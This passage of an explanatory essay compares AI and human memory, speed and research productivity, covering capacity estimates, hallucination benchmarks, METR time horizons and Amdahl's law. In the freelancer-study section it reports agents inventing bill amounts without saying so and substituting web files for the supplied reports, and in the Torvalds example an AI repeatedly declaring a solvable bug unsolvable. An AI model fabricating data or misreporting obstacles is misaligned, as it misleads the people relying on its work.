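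| A model with 7 billion weights | 14 billion | 2 bits per weight |
| The most a person could take in over 100 years | 30 billion | Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second |
| Kimi K2.6, a trillion weights, low estimate | 700 billion | 0.7 bits per weight |
| Kimi K2.6, high estimate | 2 trillion | 2 bits per weight |
| What the brain's synapses could encode | 500 trillion | 5 bits per synapse |

The low estimate for Kimi K2.6 accounts for its format, which uses only four bits of memory per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a trained model lost no knowledge when compressed to eight bits per weight, but that compressing it to four cut its capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. A model trained to use four-bit weights may lose less. Sparsity reduces capacity only slightly. In a model with 32 experts, capacity fell by a factor of 1.3, although the model used less than a tenth of its weights for any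 one token.

By these figures, Kimi K2.6 could hold 700 to 2,000 times as much as Landauer thought a person remembers, but less than a hundredth of what a person's synapses could encode. Neither ratio is a direct comparison, because Landauer's figure leaves out physical skills and the figure for models comes from training on artificial biographies repeated a thousand times. A commercial model also needs weights for grammar and reasoning, and its training data includes a lot of low-quality text.

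Even so, a large model very probably stores more facts than any person. In the experiment with junk text, capacity fell to about a twentieth of a bit per weight. At that rate, a trillion weights would still hold 50 billion bits, 50 times Landauer's estimate. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that 7 billion weights could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. This assumes that the 20 billion words in those sources contain less than 14 billion bits of distinct knowledge, which they believe but did not measure.

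Tests of real models also show that larger ones recall more facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven grades of obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a particular computer scientist. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of size. For sparse models, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number active for each token. The link between size and score is somewhat stronger because Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

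Newer models did no better on these questions than older ones of the same size, but their reasoning has improved. On standard tests, a 2026 model with 7 billion weights can match a 2023 model with 70 billion. Li's explanation is that better training can compress a skill, but a model has to store facts such as the year a student contest began, because nobody can work them out from general principles. Very fast small models, such as the one Taalas built into a chip, may therefore reason better with each generation but will still need to look up many facts.

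### Recalling things that are false

A model that lacks a fact often produces a plausible answer anyway. Li asked models about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly said that the contest existed but invented names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's hallucination rate, which is how often it guesses when it does not know the answer. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and engineering. Models have to answer from their weights, without searching, and can decline to answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 40 questions out of 100. On the other 60, a model with a hallucination rate of 28% gives about 17 wrong answers, and one with a rate of 84% gives about 50.

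Artificial Analysis (2025) reported a guessing rate of 28% in November 2025 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both knew more, but their rates were more than three times as high. Grok 4, which has 3 trillion weights according to Elon Musk, answered the most questions correctly. Larger models thus tend to know more, but a model's size does not determine how often it guesses.

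Developers have since made models more knowledgeable and better at declining to answer when unsure, though improving one can worsen the other. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones. It scored 0.57, about the same as its predecessor, Mythos 5. The newer model declined to answer less often, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A lawyer who has to check every citation might prefer the older model because it gave fewer wrong answers.

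OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that hallucinations on an internal test fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. People also remember things that never happened, as the word-list experiments showed, but nobody has given people and models the same test under the same conditions. Whichever makes more errors, it is useful that people can sense when they have never heard of something, and models are still learning when to say that they haven't.

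### Recall from long inputs

Information in the context window is more accessible than information in the weights, but the intermediate results saved for each token take up a lot of memory. A model with 80 layers that saves two lists of 1,024 numbers per layer, at two bytes per number, uses 328 kilobytes per token. The token itself is about four bytes of text, so the saved form is about 80,000 times larger. A million tokens would fill 328 gigabytes, two thirds of the space needed for all of Kimi K2.6's weights. Designs that save a running summary in most layers need much less.

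Providers charge for this memory. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists prices for OpenAI's November 2026 model, which accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input. Reading 900,000 tokens costs $14.40, or $18 if the intermediate results are saved for 30 minutes. While they are saved, each later question about the same text costs $0.72 for input. Ten questions within half an hour would cost about $24 with saving and $144 without. Saving the results for 12 hours costs $36. After that, the model has to read everything again.

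Language models in 2023 often overlooked passages in the middle of a long input, a weakness researchers called "lost in the middle". Developers then used "needle in a haystack" tests, which hide one odd sentence in a long text. These tests became too easy because the hidden sentence stands out, as a sentence about sandwiches does in a collection of essays on business.

MRCR, a harder test, uses needles that resemble each other. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, a model reads a long artificial conversation and must reproduce one particular item, such as the second poem about tapirs, so it must keep track of order as well as topic. The results below use the version with eight similar items, at or near a million tokens. The first three come from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) and the last two from OpenAI.

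| Model | Reported | Input length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

Language models' clearest memory advantage over humans is in recalling long texts they have just been given. In March, three models had context windows of the same advertised size, but one could use three times as much of its window as another. Six months later, the best model made few errors and scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. A person would need more than 50 hours just to read a million tokens, and most listeners in Sachs's experiment could no longer notice a change of wording after half a minute.

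Using many scattered pieces of information together is harder than finding one of them. In the GraphWalks test, a model receives a long list of links between nodes named with random codes. One task is to find every node that links directly to a given node. Another is to follow the links outward from a node and name all the nodes exactly a certain number of steps away. In this second task, each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake leads to errors in later steps. The score rises with the number of correct nodes the model names and falls with the number of wrong ones.

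| Task and input length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct links, 256,000 tokens | 99.96% | 99.3% | 90.1% |
| Direct links, 1 million tokens | 97.5% | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Several steps, 256,000 tokens | 91.1% | 85.9% | 73.7% |
| Several steps, 1 million tokens | 79.4% | 68.1% | 45.4% |

These results come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, which describes how the company tested the model. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI. Anthropic had clarified the instructions and corrected the scoring for its own models, so the gap between the companies' results may partly reflect different testing methods. The gap between the tasks is more reliable. With a million tokens, Mythos 5 found direct links almost perfectly but earned only about four-fifths of the maximum score when it had to follow several steps.

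A short conventional program would get all of these answers right, and a model with programming tools could write it. The test therefore matters most for material that no simple program can search, such as a thousand witness statements in which a contradiction depends on what each witness meant.

### Notes, summaries and searches

An agent that works for days produces more text than any context window holds. Systems usually deal with this by compaction, which replaces the older text with a short summary that leaves things out. OpenAI gives the example of a long debugging session, in which each compaction can drop details about why a fix failed. The agent may then try the same fix again.

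Losses build up when a system summarises its own summaries. If each round preserved 90% of the details that would matter later, about 35% would remain after ten rounds. The real rate depends on the task and on how well the model predicts what it will need. Anthropic let Mythos 5 use up to 10 million tokens on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and compacted the context whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. The model answered 88% of the questions correctly. Compaction may suit web searches unusually well, because most pages an agent visits are irrelevant and a good answer can be a single name.

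In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next and search the full text of earlier windows. If a test result isn't in the notes, the model can still look it up. OpenAI called the feature experimental when it launched in September 2026 and planned to make it the default within weeks.

Full records prevent the loss of details, but searches can still fail when the words don't match, and notes can go out of date. An agent that searches for "refund policy" may miss a file that only mentions "returns" and conclude that no policy exists. A note with a supplier's old address stays wrong until someone corrects it. People have the same problem with paper files, though an employee who has just helped the supplier move is likely to notice the mistake.

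Looking things up also takes time and tokens, because a new agent has to read a file even if it contains everything a colleague knows about a case. When Anthropic ran BrowseComp with teams of agents, teams whose members kept their context throughout a problem used fewer tokens than teams that started a new agent for each subtask. Anthropic thinks the new agents used the extra tokens to catch up.

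For rare facts, search is still more reliable than recall from the weights. Li cites Mallen and colleagues, who found that models could use search to answer questions about obscure subjects that they failed to answer from memory. This is one reason AI products combine the two. The model uses the language and general knowledge in its weights to understand a document, and takes the details from the document.

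### Storing and learning

A model can keep a perfect record of its work without getting better at it, because saving the record doesn't change the model's weights. Suppose an AI support agent handles 200 complaints about the same faulty hinge and saves every transcript. A human would recognise the fault by the tenth call. The AI agent will recognise it on the 201st only if it searches the transcripts, or if it has written a note about hinges and reads it during the call.

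Models can learn quickly within a single session. In ARC-AGI-3, they have to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments by trial and error. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, but Astra's run used a modified set-up, which may account for some of the improvement. Whatever Astra worked out was in its context window, so it would start the same game from scratch in a new session unless it had saved notes.

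Notes work well for a lesson that fits in a few sentences, such as "check the hinge first". They probably work less well for skills that people learn through long practice and can't fully describe, such as judging when a negotiation is about to collapse. A model may need changes to its weights to gain such a skill permanently. Continual learning means making these changes from ongoing experience without losing what the model learned earlier.

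One obstacle is repetition. In the capacity experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of exposures to store facts efficiently, whereas an employee can remember a client's preference after hearing it once. A developer can get around this, at some expense, by training on many generated paraphrases of a new fact. Another obstacle is forgetting. Li cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who showed that models retain facts less well over successive stages of fine-tuning, which is further training on more specialised material. The new training changes weights that older knowledge also depends on.

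Customers may not want a model's weights to change. OpenAI offers fixed "snapshots" of its models so that their behaviour stays consistent, and a business that has tested one version has good reason to keep it. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TrustList reports that it doesn't for GPT-6.2 Astra either. A company that uses these models can teach them only through the context window and external stores.

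Knowledge in the weights lags behind events. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of 18 May, so its weights were already six months out of date. It can read this morning's news through a search, but that information comes from the external store. In this respect, the best models of 2026 are like a well-read person who cannot form new long-term memories and relies on an excellent notebook.

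### Copies and shared updates

Unlike a brain, a language model's weights are a file that a computer can copy exactly. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes, which can be sent over a connection of 10 gigabits a second in less than seven minutes. Anthropic uses the same weights for Claude Mythos 5, which is available to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards and is available to everyone else.

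Copies could also learn from each other's experience, as Bostrom imagined. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested a specific version of this to Jacob Steinhardt, who included it in his forecast for 2030. Suppose a million copies of a model each talk to a different user. Each copy calculates small changes to all its weights that would have improved its answers in that conversation. A central server averages the changes and sends the result to all the copies. They are then identical again, and each has learned from a million conversations.

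People can't copy what they have learned directly from one brain to another, because no two brains have the same wiring and a change that helps one would be useless in another. They have to put what they know into words. At the 39 bits a second that Coupé and colleagues measured for speech, reciting the two trillion bits that a model with a trillion weights might hold would take about 1,600 years.

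Steinhardt estimated that a million copies could learn in parallel in this way, each at human speed. A million days is about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounded down to 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning per day. The figure of a million copies had two separate justifications:

- If training the 2030 model took no more than 1.2 years, the hardware behind Steinhardt's forecast of 1.8 million years of work could run at least 1.5 million copies.
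- If 250 million people a day each asked for about six minutes' worth of text, the model would produce a million days of text every day. ChatGPT had 13 million daily users in January 2023, so this required roughly a twentyfold increase.

Averaging so many changes at once is plausible because developers already train models on batches of millions of examples. Beyond a certain batch size, however, additional examples are mostly redundant. A million conversations on the same day will include thousands of nearly identical requests for help with a cover letter. Simultaneous conversations also cannot build on each other. A person who spends 2,500 days learning chemistry can use the first year's lessons in the second, whereas 2,500 copies of a model that each spend one day on it all start at the same point.

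The estimate also counts how much text the copies encounter, not how much they learn from it, and models train on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much text as a person takes in. Dividing 2,500 years by these numbers gives between nine days and two and a half years of human learning per day, so even the lowest result is nine times a person's rate. The adjustment is crude because a trained model may learn new material more efficiently than an untrained one.

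The copies would best learn whatever many users have in common. A fact that comes up in a single conversation would have little effect on the average, just as a fact with few exposures took up little room in Allen-Zhu and Li's models. Shared updates might teach a model how people react to bad news, but an external store would remain a better place to record one client's dislike of phone calls. Privacy protections can also limit what the copies learn. OpenAI lets eligible business customers choose "Zero Data Retention", which leaves no conversation to learn from later.

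The leading commercial models do not share updates in the way Hinton described. Each version's weights are fixed, so what a developer learns from its use can reach the weights only in a later version. Models also learn from one another more indirectly, since Anthropic's training data include text that other models generated. The fastest way for models to share information today is through shared files, where one agent can save a note and a thousand others can read it a second later.

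Copying a model also copies its mistakes. Li found that models with the same weights tend to give the same wrong answers about rare facts, consistently enough that these answers can reveal whether two products share a model. Asking a hundred copies for a second opinion is therefore much less useful than asking a hundred people who learned the subject separately.

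## Timed contests between people and AI systems

Games were the first contests in which people and machines competed under the same time limits. In August 1994 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a two-game match to Chess Genius, a program running on an ordinary PC. Each side had 25 minutes per game. Such programs were still far behind at the slower pace of tournaments, and even in 1997, as Erdil noted, they needed vastly more time than the best players to play as well. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at tournament pace that year, was a supercomputer with purpose-built chess chips.

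Chess programs generally did better against people in fast games than in slow ones, because strong players gained more than the programs did from extra time to think. Deep Blue needed a large speed advantage to make up for its weaker judgement. It examined about 200 million positions a second, compared with a few at most for a grandmaster, and won its six-game match against Garry Kasparov in 1997 by a single point.

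StarCraft II players don't take turns, so acting quickly can win a battle. In January 2019 DeepMind announced its AlphaStar program had beaten two professional players, each by five games to none. AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than they did, but in battles it issued bursts of precise commands that no human could match. After players complained, DeepMind limited the program to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds and made it view the map through a movable camera, as people do. The limited version still ranked above 99.8% of players on the game's public servers, so speed accounted for only part of its success.

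### Research engineering against the clock

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 61 machine-learning experts with several AI agents on the same seven research-engineering tasks. The experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. One task was to make a training program run faster, and another was to write a faster kernel, a small program that runs directly on a GPU. Every human and AI agent received a working but poor solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs, and a way to score their own progress.

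The tasks were hard but not hopeless. In eight hours, 82% of the experts' attempts made some progress, and 24% matched or beat a strong solution that the organisers had prepared. The comparison with the best AI agents depended on the time budget:

| Total time budget per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
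| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

A budget could cover several separate attempts, of which only the best counted. For the experts, 32 hours meant four people working eight hours each. An agent could likewise split eight hours into sixteen half-hour attempts. The budget therefore limits the total hours worked, and agents running side by side would finish in less time than the table shows.

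The agents did well in two hours by trying many solutions. Wijk and colleagues report that they submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. On the kernel task, agents running on two different models each found a solution that beat those of all nine experts who had tried the task.

An agent can make up for a low success rate by submitting more solutions. If each of its solutions has a 5% chance of succeeding, and it submits 20 in the time a person submits two, it has a 64% chance of at least one success. Each of the person's solutions would need a 40% chance of succeeding to match that. But the agent benefits only because the scoring program identifies a good solution immediately. If a person had to read all 20, that would take up much of the time saved.

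The experts gained more from extra time than the agents did. They probably spent much of the first two hours understanding the problem, and their later attempts could build on that understanding. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks probably made the agents look better than they would in most real research, which has a larger scope, vaguer goals and slower feedback. But the agents cost far less than the experts, so the same amount of money would have allowed them many more attempts.

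### METR's comparisons in 2026

The agents in RE-Bench ran on two 2024 models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR, the non-profit that ran the contest, has since tested much stronger models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public models of November 2026 usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

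Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do see improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But speed helps less on these tasks, because a system can't use an automatic score to choose among a hundred attempts.

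METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is based on how long tasks take skilled people, not how long they take models. Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its human times on professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. METR pays them to do the tasks as quickly as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. They start each task with no background knowledge of it, as a new employee would, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. Each task must also be a coherent whole. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done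 a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour.

METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary with the provider and the set-up, but it says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. It attributes much of the difference to agents taking fewer steps, since they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. The knowledge stored in a model's weights can therefore save more time than generating tokens faster would.

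Speed helps little on tasks that an agent cannot do at all. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours did on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. Rerunning it or running more copies would help only with the remaining third.

Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

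*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, another reanalysis, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time of the horizons, which Kinniment and colleagues now put at about 3.6 months, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizon of any particular model was much less certain. If the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, a ten-hour horizon could really be about four hours, or 23.

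METR has also begun to time people who work with AI. In a pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a training program run faster, a task much like one in RE-Bench. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two models. Those with the newer model, Claude Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

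That is a 1.8-fold speed-up from better AI at equal quality, the kind of measurement a claim about end-to-end speed requires. But it counts only the time people actively worked, not the time they left the model running. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it can't show how much faster the participants were than unaided people. The pilot also covered only one task, with a score that a computer can calculate.

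### Freelancers and agents on the same jobs

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared people and agents on a wider range of office work, using 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. The researchers hired three qualified freelancers for each task and let them use any software they liked. They gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands.

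| | Freelancers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time on tasks both completed | Baseline | 88.3% less, or about 8.5 times as fast |
| Success rate | Baseline | 32.5% to 49.5% lower |
| Average cost per task | $24.79 | $0.94 or $2.39 (OpenHands only) |

The time figure comes only from tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed, so agents that gave up early don't distort it. The agents worked quickly partly because they wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design, where most people use a mouse. They also took 96.4% fewer actions than the freelancers, but that number exaggerates the difference because an agent can type an entire file in one action.

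The agents made mistakes that would be serious if no one caught them. In one task, an agent that couldn't read scanned bills invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying they were invented. Another had trouble extracting figures from the company reports it had been given, so it searched the web and used different files. The freelancers often did more than the instructions required. Two thirds of those who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent designed only for laptops.

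Failures reduce the end-to-end speed-up. Suppose a job takes a person 100 minutes and an agent 12, checking the agent's work takes 10 minutes, and the person has to redo half the jobs from scratch. The average job then takes 12 + 10 + 50 = 72 minutes, so an agent that is more than eight times as fast as a person makes the work only 1.4 times as fast. If the agent failed one time in ten, the average would be 32 minutes and the speed-up 3.1 times. That improvement in quality would save 40 minutes per job, while making the original agent instant would save only 12.

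Some of the freelancers used AI tools themselves. Wang and colleagues found that those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they spent time checking and correcting the results. About a quarter of the 48 human workflows involved AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps, so the 17.7% figure is weak evidence based on only about three people. Wang and colleagues add that these people may have been less skilled to begin with.

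The Manus agent had failed a data-analysis task because it couldn't get through the folders to find the files. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This was one task with 2025 agents, and current agents should have far less trouble with folders. Still, a little human work can make a fast system useful if someone knows what work is needed.

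### From faster tokens to finished work

Every comparison so far changes the worker as well as the speed. Er reports a test in which Cerebras isolated speed by running the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, faster. The Ultrafast tier was "up to 14 times" faster, but on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, it finished equally good work only 5.6 times faster. Amdahl's law, which also limits the gain from extra copies, accounts for the difference, because faster token generation shortens only part of each task.

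Suppose that a job takes time *T*, and that generating tokens takes a fraction *f* of it. If tokens arrive *k* times as fast, that part shrinks from *fT* to *fT*/*k*, while everything else still takes (1 − *f*)*T*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the end-to-end speed-up:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

However large *k* becomes, *S* stays below 1/(1 − *f*). The formula can also be turned round to find *f* from a measured speed-up:

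*f* = (1 − 1/*S*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

With *S* = 5.6 and *k* = 14, *f* is about 0.88. In a 100-minute job, the model spent about 88 minutes generating tokens and 12 on everything else. The faster tier cut the 88 minutes to just over six, for a total of about 18. If tokens arrived instantly, the job would still take nearly 12 minutes, a speed-up of about 8.7 times.

This calculation assumes that the tasks received the full 14-fold gain, but "up to" 14 could mean less. If the real gain was smaller, token generation must have taken up more of the original time to produce the same result, and the limit would be higher:

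| Real gain in token speed | Share of time spent generating tokens | Speed-up with instant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14 times | 88% | 8.7 times |
| 10 times | 91% | 11.5 times |
| 8 times | 94% | 16 times |
| 6 times | 99% | 70 times |

The 8.7 figure is therefore the lowest limit consistent with Cerebras's result. The company that sells the hardware ran the test, and the time does not include human review.

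Cerebras also raced Ultrafast against another model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. According to Er, Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes to reach comparable accuracy. Ultrafast generates tokens 11 times as fast as Fable 5 but finished the exam only seven times as fast. Amdahl's law can't explain this gap by itself, because the two models may have written different amounts of text for each question.

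Other kinds of work involve much more time that faster token generation can't reduce. Nakamura (2026), in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots*, divides an agent's running time into prefill, decode and a long series of tool runs, observations and decisions. The example is a graphics driver bug that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, tracked down with AI help. The fix changed one line, but finding it took 24 rounds of extra debugging code and 18 restarts of the system. If each restart and test took five minutes, the restarts alone would take an hour and a half at any token speed. The AI also repeatedly concluded that the problem was unsolvable, and would have stopped sooner if Torvalds had let it.

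A fast model can sometimes avoid waiting by preparing several tests at once and running them on different machines. Amdahl's law assumes that the steps of a job stay the same, so its limit on speedup doesn't apply if the worker finds a shorter way to do the job. Finding one depends more on skill than on speed.

### Speeding up research

Claims that AI will speed up research many times over depend on the same arithmetic. The best-known estimates come from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary AI company and estimates how much faster AI makes its algorithmic progress, meaning the discovery of better ways to train and run models:

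| Date in the scenario | AI workforce | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Coding assistants | 1.5 times |
| March 2027 | The equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, at 30 times human speed | 4 times |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies, each better than any human AI researcher, at about 50 times human speed | 50 times |

In the AI 2027 scenario, progress speeds up less than the AIs' thinking does. In March 2027, the AI workforce can do the work of 1.5 million excellent coders, but progress is only four times as fast because the company runs short of computing power for experiments and gains less and less from extra coding.

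The estimate for September is much harder to defend. For research to go 50 times as fast, the work that AI cannot speed up must take no more than 2% of the time the whole project takes today. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 for thinking and programming and 40 waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the thinking and programming 50 times as fast, that work takes 1.2 days, but the project still takes 41.2 days, which is only 2.4 times as fast. To finish in two days, the researchers would have to fit the experiments into less than one day.

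Researchers can spend less time on experiments by running them on smaller models, stopping unpromising ones early, running many at once, or choosing them so well that they need far fewer. Running many at once takes more chips, which the AI researchers also need for their own thinking. The other methods require judgement about which results will carry over to larger models, so it matters that the AI workforce in the scenario becomes better than any human at research, not just faster. A reader who doubts that such judgement can replace most experiments has reason to reject the 50-fold estimate, even if they accept the assumed thinking speed.

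*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), co-written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, argues that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, based on growth in the number of AI systems doing research. At the rates it gives, the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the supply of chips to run models grows about 2.5-fold. AI research effort would therefore grow about 25-fold in a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI and human research effort were equal at the start of a year, their total would be about 13 times as large at the end of it.

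As with Solomonoff's equations, however, more research effort does not necessarily bring proportionally faster discoveries. For all technology to develop ten times faster, unavoidable waiting can take up at most a tenth of today's development time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that gains would be uneven. It expects the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, where researchers can rely mostly on reasoning or simulation, and slower progress in particle physics and drug development.

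### Evidence from inside the AI companies

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

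Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027* and thinks AI could be improving itself with little human help in less than a year. Others had expected much less. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The public can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mowshowitz notes that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, and METR adds that much of it could support more than one interpretation. A doubling of research speed also doesn't show how far the acceleration will go, because under Amdahl's law the limit could be, for example, 2.1 times or 50 times the original speed.

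Sceptics point to AI systems' performance on ordinary research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on how long a task their models can complete with 80% success when used inside the companies. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The task lengths in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

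The kind of task probably explains much of the gap. METR chooses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Its measurements may therefore be accurate for those tasks but a poor guide to how quickly AI will take over a research department. Naam's comparison doesn't contradict METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled, because AI can make researchers much more productive without completing long projects by itself.

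### More ideas than experiments

Outside the AI companies, scientists report modest time savings. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. If they work 40 hours a week, they now do the same work in 33, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Nearly half of them used AI every day, yet this speed-up is far smaller than the ratio between a model's writing speed and a person's.

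Scientists spend some of the time they save with AI checking its output. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it on checking and 46% spent more than a quarter, Codreanu told Scientific American (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The savings are the scientists' own estimates, and most of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI.

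The survey's most useful result for the dispute about research speed is that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI raises the number it comes up with from ten to 30, it gains 20 untested hypotheses every month and still publishes ten results. It benefits only if AI also helps it choose the ten most worth testing or makes each test quicker.

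Scientists use AI mostly in the stages of research that involve text. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists followed up about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checks or changes. In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it completes research tasks faster. They may well be right, but halving the time it takes to draft papers will not double the rate of discovery if cell cultures take just as long to grow.

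The value of speed therefore depends heavily on how quickly an idea can be tested, whether by experiment or by computer. Zitnik (2026) explains in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and the search for better programs, a computer can often check a candidate solution at almost no cost as soon as the AI produces it. Systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and often gives only a partial answer. Automated laboratories could help, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work involving animals is much harder to automate.

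## Speed in markets, cyberattack and software

In some contests, the first to act takes the whole prize, so even a tiny lead is valuable. Speed matters less in ordinary work, where a client who receives a report a day later usually loses little. Fast automated systems already compete in financial markets, computer security and software development, but speed decides the winner much more often in some of these fields than in others.

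### Races on the stock exchange

In the 1990s, people still handled most financial trades. Computers now handle nearly all of them in the major markets, and trading has become cheaper. The fastest firms also compete in what economists call latency arbitrage. Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share at 100 pence when news from another market raises its value to 101. The firm hurries to cancel its offer while its rivals hurry to buy at the old price. They all see the same news, and the exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the firm whose message arrives first wins without needing any special insight.

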